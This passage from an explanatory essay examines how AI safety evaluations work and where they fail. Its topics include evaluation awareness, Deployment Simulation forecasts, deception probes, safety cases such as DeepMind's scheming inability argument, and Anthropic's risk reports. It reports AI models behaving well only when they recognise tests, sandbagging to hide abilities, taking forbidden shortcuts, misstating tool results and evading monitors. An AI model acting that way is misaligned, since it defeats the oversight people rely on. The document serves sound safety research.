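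Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. The method turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Requests within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on how Kaur produced the numbers. The average similarity between the benchmarks and the real queries was about 0.055. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

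The benchmarks were never meant to represent ordinary use, and this is good evidence that they don't. Most of the real queries are ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to behaviour, since Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer.

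### Agents that behave well only in tests

With ordinary software, testers can usually assume that a program handles an input the same way in testing as in use. One exception was Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test, but engineers had to program that deliberately. A language model can learn to tell tests from use without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

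Suppose an agent would misbehave in a fraction p of its runs in use. It recognises a fraction r of the tests, whatever the task, and behaves well in all of those. It then misbehaves in only (1 − r)p of the test runs. By the rule of three, n clean tests limit that product to about 3/n, so

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r)).

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on p is 1 in 1,000 if the agent recognises none of the tests, but 1 in 10 if it recognises 99% of them. In the second case, a bound of 1 in 1,000 would take 300,000 clean tests. If the agent recognises every test, the tests put no bound on p. Its results are the same as those of an agent that always behaves well, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 however many tests the company runs.

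### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was ranked as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

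These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model that can do so may never consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat direct questioning as an upper bound, but the bound depends on the model answering honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on the method. Questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another, and in one experiment 11% of the variation came from which model had written the real transcripts. The public transcripts are also unlikely to match any company's actual traffic.

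Reading what a model writes is a poor way to find out whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. A simple measurement of each model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it recognised a test, and the measurement hardly predicted which answers contained one. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks, so the measurement may partly reflect the style of exam questions.

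A model can also behave differently in tests and in use when its reasoning contains no detectable mention of a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use a harmless programming habit more often in tests. After they removed every detectable mention of a test from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7% remained between its behaviour in tests and in use. In a smaller model, the gap was 65%.

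Newer models are more likely to mention that they are being tested or to let it affect their choices. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for choices shaped by awareness of a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such choices in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema objects, the company gave little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so nobody can correct the safety scores for them.

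### The effect on safety scores

Several studies suggest that models look safer than they are when they know they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work linking models' spontaneous mentions of a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. The research company Goodfire and AISI found such inflation in open models, according to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*. This link doesn't establish that awareness causes the refusals, because a blatantly harmful request may make a model both suspect a test and be more likely to refuse.

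Changing the model's internal activity is a more direct test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes suppressing one internal signal associated with tests. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on one task, in which peralice told two models that they were in a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without this information and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%, so someone who tested only that model would have concluded that the information made almost no difference. peralice calls the work very tentative.

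Models can also behave worse in tests than in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test changed little. Telling it the test's real purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The models with the largest gaps also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

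A test that makes an agent look worse than it is may keep the company from releasing a useful product, but it doesn't create false assurance. Whether tests make an agent look better or worse varies between models and situations, so testers have to measure it each time. To do that, they need real behaviour to compare with, which they usually don't have until after release.

### Replaying real conversations

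One way to close the gap is to build the test from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a method, which the company calls Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove personal identifiers.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
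4. Use another model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count them again in real conversations and compare.

This makes Q close to P by construction, so the linking assumption now requires only that people use the new model much as they used the old one.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast the rates of 20 undesirable behaviours for GPT-5.4 and retrospectively made similar forecasts for earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be 15 or 6.7.

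In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing them publicly before checking the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March, before the model's release, and revised ones on 20 April, after it. They didn't look at the results until 21 April, so the revised forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

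The table gives some of the results per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

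The method did best on the behaviour in the second row, where the rate tripled between the two models and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It did worst on the one in the last row, where its forecast was 21 times too low. For that behaviour, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor would have given a more accurate forecast.

Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no more accurate than this simple assumption. But developers most need to know about large changes, and the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When Williams and colleagues pooled large changes from three releases, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

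Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the study covered successive versions of similar models, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

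The method also does well on evaluation awareness. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript of the model's behaviour came from a test. Another monitor looked for reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader would want.

| Source of the transcripts | Taken for a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
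| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

If a model can't distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, it can't behave well only in the simulated ones. The nearly equal rates in the first two rows are good evidence that GPT-5.2 couldn't tell the two kinds apart, but a stronger model may notice a difference that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Rare failures and agents in the simulation

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The company with the database wants no more than 1 deletion in 10 million runs. Even if each run counted as a single message, that limit would be 50 times lower than the lowest rate OpenAI expects the method to measure.

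For new kinds of misbehaviour, the threshold is higher still. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000, and their audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. For that many conversations, the rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 233,000, but it assumes that the audit detects every case. Williams and colleagues assumed only that it detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Their evidence that the audit can detect such behaviours is thin, consisting mainly of one fairly common behaviour, the disguised use of the browser as a calculator, which the audit would have found before the release of GPT-5.1.

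The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Each simulation covers a single response, so it can't show how a user and a model influence each other over a longer exchange. The model that counts misbehaviour often relies on the tested model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future.

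Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and servers. Letting an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to imitate the tools, giving it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. It tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its employees. A judge model was shown pairs of runs and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the additional information, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

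The company with the database could similarly replay its old tasks against a copy of its systems. The result would depend on details that a judge of realism might never notice. For example, if the simulated cloud provider reported that the backups had survived a call like the one at PocketOS, the simulation would look realistic but miss the worst part of the failure.

Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations. OpenAI tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the method is still accurate enough to give outsiders a rough check on common misbehaviour.

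### Evidence from inside the model

A realistic simulation makes tests harder to recognise, but a model might have a goal that affects its behaviour only in some rare situation. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no behavioural test can establish that a model lacks such a hidden objective. A model that hides its objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so better questions and more skilled testers can't tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that such safety claims, which some laws now call for, need evidence from inside the model.

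One source of such evidence is a linear probe. While a model writes an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, a. Researchers collect these lists for answers they know to be honest or deceptive, then find weights w and a constant b such that the score

s = w · a + b

is usually high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. The probe flags any new answer whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest answers.

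Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite an auditing game in which teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. This supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the tools themselves helped, because the team without the tools also lacked the data. But in the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could examine the models' internal activity still cleared a model that was hiding its abilities.

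### A probe on a million answers

A probe with these error rates sounds reliable, but deception may be rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 100 answers in a million are deceptive:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

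The probe flags about 10,000 answers, fewer than 1 in 100 of them correctly, and misses five deceptive ones. Checking every flagged answer would take about 168 hours at one minute each. Reading an answer also may not reveal whether it is deceptive, which was the reason for using a probe. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500 instead of 1 in 100.

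The probe is still useful. An answer it doesn't flag has about a 1 in 198,000 chance of being deceptive, compared with 1 in 10,000 without the probe. If the company can hold back every flagged answer, it stops 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and delays 1% of the rest.

The probe is much less useful for proving that the model never deceives anyone. If none of the million answers were deceptive, it would still raise about 10,000 flags, give or take 100 by chance. If 100 were deceptive, it would raise only about 94 more, so the number of flags hardly helps to distinguish a model that sometimes deceives from one that never does.

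These figures also assume that deception in use resembles the examples used to build the probe. If the model deceives in a new way, the probe may miss all 100 cases, and running it again on the same answers won't help. When a probe raises no flags, that is a null result, and its value depends on positive controls and on whether test results carry over to use, as with a clean behavioural test.

### What Seth and Sankarapu concede

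Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal evidence isn't yet good enough to replace behavioural tests. Networks store many features in overlapping patterns, so a probe may respond reliably to something that plays no part in the behaviour it is meant to detect. A developer could also train a model to produce the pattern a probe measures. Independent auditors usually lack the access that the probe study and the auditing game required.

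Seth and Sankarapu propose combining a probe with two other kinds of evidence. Activation patching changes parts of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes too. Comparing the model before and after safety training shows whether the pattern appeared when it should have. Agreement between the three would be stronger evidence than any one of them. The two authors think probes and small-scale patching are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but describe full patching on models of more than 405 billion as aspirational. They want governments to demand narrower claims from developers if the proposed trials can't produce reproducible results.

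They also say they would change their minds if testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without any internal evidence. They would do the same if internal evidence were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing a well-behaved model from one that is good at appearing well-behaved.

### Frequent harms and hidden objectives

Engineers rely on test results and statistical limits to approve aircraft and medical devices, without proving that every failure is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests of AI models can likewise be good enough for claims that testers can define precisely, such as limits on demographic bias or on a narrow ability. They object to extending the comparison to hidden objectives, because engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how AI models do.

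The evidence supports the reply for frequent harms. By Kaur's figures, existing benchmarks are large enough to detect a harm that occurs in 1 response in 100, as long as the prompts resemble real use. Deployment Simulation estimates the rates of rarer harms, which occur tens or hundreds of times in 100,000 responses, usually to within a factor of three. Some of these harms are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. Behavioural tests can therefore measure how often a model engages in a well-defined form of deception, although they can't establish that it has no hidden objective.

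The argument that a deceptive model and an honest one leave the same record is strongest when a model recognises nearly every test, as GPT-5.2 did with conventional ones. It is weaker when tests look like ordinary use, because the model would then have to conceal its objective in ordinary use as well. An objective that the model never acts on in common situations does little harm there. The model could still act on its objective when a rare opportunity arises, such as finding an administrator's password, and a random sample of past conversations may not contain one.

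The known database incidents were mistakes. An agent that confuses two servers has no reason to be more careful in a test, so replaying real tasks is a good way to estimate how often it does this, provided the replays include servers that are easy to confuse. If the company also wants to rule out an agent that deletes data on purpose when it gets the chance, neither the replays nor today's probes can do so. Giving the agent credentials that the server won't accept for deletion protects the data in both cases.

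## Arguing that a harm will not occur

The company with the database now has several kinds of evidence about its coding agent, including a list of its permissions, a series of tests that found no problems and a replay of old tasks. This evidence doesn't prove that the agent will never destroy customer data, but the company still has to decide whether to use the agent. Engineers in other industries justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

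*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. People often leave out the arguments. The paper cites a published safety case sketch that attached evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A model's failure on 50 hacking tasks, for example, would support that claim only if there were some reason to think the tasks cover the attacks that matter.

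The claim at the top of a safety case is usually that harm is acceptably unlikely in a given use and over a given period, which is much weaker than "never". The company could claim:

*From January to June, while version 4 of the agent does the company's usual coding tasks with its current tools, the chance that it causes a permanent loss of customer data is below 1%.*

The company has to choose the 1% itself. It can't find the right figure by testing the agent, because that figure depends on how bad the loss would be and how much the agent is worth to the company.

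### A safety case for the database agent

Suppose the agent's account can add customer records and clear login sessions, but can't delete or overwrite customer records. The company also makes a backup every night. The company argues that customer data will be lost for good only if the agent gets past the server's permissions and the backups also fail.

The table gives a defeater for each step. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

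| Step | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't delete or overwrite customer records | The account's permissions, and a failed attempt by each known route | An old configuration file contains an administrator's password |
| The company can restore the data from backups | A successful restore last month | The agent's cloud credentials can also delete the backups |
| Permanent loss requires both barriers to fail | A diagram of where the data is stored | Records added since last night aren't in any backup |
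| Nothing important changes before the end of June | A rule that engineers review every change to the model, tools and permissions | The cloud provider changes what one of its commands does |

The company can deal with a defeater by removing the problem, narrowing the claim, or accepting the remaining risk and explaining why. To remove the problem, it can search its files for passwords and move the backups to an account the agent can't reach. If it starts making backups every hour, it can narrow the top claim to cover only losses of more than an hour's data.

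Some defeaters matter much more than others. Suppose the engineers estimate a 5% chance that the agent gets past the permissions within six months, and a 5% chance that the backups then fail. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of permanent loss is 0.25%, well below the 1% limit. But if one failure can defeat both barriers, as at PocketOS, the chance of permanent loss could be as high as 5%. The 5% figures are only the engineers' judgments, but including them in the case lets others challenge them.

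The 3,000 clean test runs do little to rule out harm to customer data. They bound the rate of wrong deletions at 1 in 1,000, which would still allow 1,800 deletions over the 1.8 million runs in six months. The same bound may be good enough for login sessions, where a wrong deletion only means somebody has to log in again.

Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they didn't crash in tests. They criticise many AI safety cases for relying on a developer's failure to find problems in a finished model.

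### Inability arguments

An inability argument depends on the model itself, not on what surrounds the agent as in the database case. The argument is that the model will not cause a harm, whatever its inclinations, because it lacks the capability to do so.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers usually build such an argument. They list the ways in which a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that require similar abilities but are safe to run, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it can't do the dangerous tasks either. With D for "the model can do the dangerous task" and P for "the model succeeds at the proxy task", the reasoning is:

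D → P, and ¬P, therefore ¬D.

This argument is valid, but D → P has to hold for every way of doing the dangerous task. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a bank's network, and they use its ability to find new software flaws as the proxy. A model that fails the proxy test might still get in by phoning an employee and asking for a password.

The argument also assumes that the developers have thought of every relevant threat. If nobody considers phone calls, nobody tests them, and the list of results looks just as complete without them. The argument further assumes that the testers brought out everything the model can do.

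Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because testers can try to understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to do so for an AI acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that people don't notice. That difference is real, but a safety case can support a claim that harm is unlikely without excluding every unknown route, as long as it gives some reason to think that such routes are unlikely too.

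Arguments about future models often depend on a precursor, an ability that developers expect to appear before the dangerous one. These arguments must also assume that the gap between the two abilities is longer than the gap between tests. For example, a developer might test each time the computing power used has quadrupled since the last test. If the precursor appears just after one test and the dangerous ability appears at three times the computing power used by that test, the model becomes dangerous before the next one. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how large the gap between the abilities will be, or whether there will be one.

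### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument in detail.

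It has two branches. One is that severe harm (H) requires both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans (T) and at least basic situational awareness (A), which means knowing facts about oneself and one's surroundings and being able to use them. The other is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these:

H → (T ∧ A), and ¬T ∨ ¬A, therefore ¬H.

The evidence for the second branch came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something subversive and then remove the traces. In another, it had to get prohibited content past a monitor.

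It is easier to show that a model lacks either stealth or awareness than to show that it lacks a particular one of them. If the tests make it 90% likely that the model lacks stealth and 90% likely that it lacks awareness, and the errors are unrelated, there is a 99% chance that it lacks at least one. But the errors could be related, because a model that deliberately underperformed could distort both sets of results.

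Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to show that both abilities were missing, which would be only 81% likely on the same figures. They pointed out that a model without situational awareness could get the information it needs from its instructions, and that one without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. Both points are objections to the first branch, because if severe harm does require both abilities, showing that one is missing is enough.

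### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers from the safety industry, AI governance and machine learning each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who write safety cases for their own products.

Their strongest objection was to the premise about stealth. DeepMind had compared the model to an employee, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as good at hiding as those people. In the diagram of the case, this became the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm".

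Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples in which causing harm required no skill at hiding. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

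The CrowdStrike example refutes the claim as worded. Knight Capital doesn't, at least by the reviewers' own definition, which sets the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion. Both were also accidents, and DeepMind's argument was about an AI that causes harm on purpose. Neither example refutes the narrower premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm *deliberately*, but they still give reason to doubt it, because if a harmful change can pass every check by accident, so can a deliberate one that looks like an accident. Société Générale, which the review mentions only briefly, is a better counterexample. The bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008 on positions that one of its traders had concealed.

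The tests were also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them by using tools badly or giving up too early. Barrett and colleagues found only two of the five stealth tests, the two described above, very informative. In another, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, but that test measures persuasion more than stealth.

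They found moderate support for the claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and doesn't reliably show the kinds of awareness that DeepMind tested. They found only weak support for the broader claims that it lacks the stealth and awareness needed to cause harm in real use. They didn't publish likelihood ratios, because the tests overlap and any numbers would have been highly subjective.

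### Three counter-cases and a reply

Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion:

- *The tests can't support the claim.* DeepMind did nothing to rule out deliberate underperformance, and mostly tested the model without the tools and memory it might have in use. In other industries, no known method of testing a system from the outside can support failure rates as low as 1 in a billion.
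- *The case relies on human oversight that it doesn't describe.* AI can act faster than people and produce more than they can review, and reviewers who are tired or in a hurry miss things.
- *Tests of the product aren't enough.* They don't show whether the company controls later changes to the model, protects the test software from the model itself, or keeps up its oversight when this becomes expensive.

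The first counter-case sets too high a standard for ruling out sandbagging. The review lists the lack of a proof against it among the case's gaps, but tests can't prove that a model isn't hiding any abilities, because that is another universal claim. A fairer standard would be serious attempts to bring out hidden abilities, such as the training on correct demonstrations that Taylor and colleagues used.

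The reviewers called the case's tests thoughtful and the decision to publish them commendable, and they liked that the case avoided the harder problem of proving that the model is aligned. They also said that the case's gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind.

DeepMind had a small part in the review, clarifying the main claim beforehand and getting a chance to comment on a draft. But Phuong and colleagues had already answered some of the criticism by listing many of the same defeaters. They acknowledged that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that they had compared the model with very few people, and that a company might, for economic reasons, oversee AI less closely than it oversees its staff. They argued that the case would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues replied that DeepMind hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why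 they were acceptable.

That reply is fair if DeepMind relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model. The reviewers couldn't tell whether it had, or whether the case was exploratory research, and their standards are harsh for a research paper.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A developer that can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can act as if the model has it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company was concerned that the model might be able to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

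Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability it was testing for. But Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for its stricter standard, ASL-3, so it applied the standard as a precaution. It added that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has reached it.

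Anthropic's policy at the time made the stricter standard the default. According to its announcement, the standard applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it, so an inconclusive test led to more protection.

The safeguards included more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, and classifiers that blocked a narrow range of dangerous content, initially only about biological weapons. The classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

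The company still needed an inability argument, but for a higher threshold. It determined that Opus 4 didn't need the next standard up, ASL-4. After taking a precaution like this, a developer has to argue only that the model lacks a more extreme ability, which is easier to defend until models improve again.

By February 2026, Anthropic was having trouble with another threshold, for models that automate AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

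### How risk reports word their claims

In such reports, Anthropic argues that risks are low, without claiming that they are zero. Its 2025 pilot report called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", according to a review by METR (2025).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into claims worded with different degrees of likelihood. It says models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that no one has noticed. Four weaker claims support the second claim, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely".

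Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion. Suppose there are four, and two each divide the odds of misalignment by 5 while the other two each divide them by 2. Together they divide the odds by 100, but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could mislead the people who assess its alignment, and earlier models could have misled their assessors in the same way.

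Anthropic also explicitly states the assumption that "threat modeling is sufficient", which Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to declare. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. These disclosures make the argument easier to challenge, which is to the company's credit. But no single event can refute the claim that a risk is "low", and two readers who agree with that claim may have very different numbers in mind.

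The ratings do change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also retroactively revised its assessment for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The commentary describes the company as less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, now that models have become too good for its best tests to measure further progress.

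### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these arguments, usually agreeing with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning.

| Subject of the review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible risk | Agrees, but finds several subclaims weak |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low risk | Agrees, but not on the evidence in the report |
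| Automated research, August 2026 | Low risk | Agrees, but thinks models may have crossed the early warning threshold |

METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusions about sabotage if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are useful evidence about common problems, but they couldn't have justified the release because they came after it.

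METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to be much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the survey. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because in METR's own tests Opus 4.6 had been incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

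In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low for the models of July 2026, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to give notice before the risk becomes high.

Readers can't fully check that conclusion. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to list which important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

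The review of the August report's section on misalignment was weak for a different reason, because it was based only on the report itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

### Who has to prove what

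The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer has to show that a model is safe, an inconclusive result leads to stricter safeguards or a delay, but if critics have to show that it is dangerous, the developer can go ahead.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify each one, and have outside experts review them. If the justifications are inadequate, they want development of high-risk systems to stop. Since they think nobody can currently justify some of these assumptions for autonomous AI, their rule might stop the most advanced work altogether. They would accept that result, but people who think the danger is remote will see it as a reason to reject the rule.

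Another objection is that safety cases are a poor way to find out the truth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A developer who has to argue for safety has a reason to look for evidence of safety. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers have long known this problem as "paper safety", where a safety case only justifies a decision already made. They propose starting the case when development starts and revising it until the system goes out of use, so that it can still change the design. This would help, but the developer would still have an interest in concluding that the system is safe.

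In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want independent experts to check developers' claims with access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance and say that the two highest aren't feasible yet. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. An auditor who finds no deception is like a tester who finds no harmful behaviour, since both results depend on what the search could have found.

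Outside scrutiny can help even before the auditors start work. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered the test runs that its first search for security incidents had missed.

### What the law asks for

Current laws mostly require developers to describe how they manage risks. They don't require proof that a harm won't occur. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in California, New York and the European Union as of April 2026.

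California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have largely the same text. Developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. They must also report on the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan.

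The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can do this by following its Code of Practice, which involves considering whether models could automate AI research and guarding against models that copy themselves out of the company's control. Developers who don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

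An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to assess safety, but the governor vetoed it and SB 53 left that requirement out. Seth and Sankarapu say that the new law kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. They distinguish legal sufficiency from verification, because a developer can satisfy a law with its own documents even if no outsider could check the claims in them.

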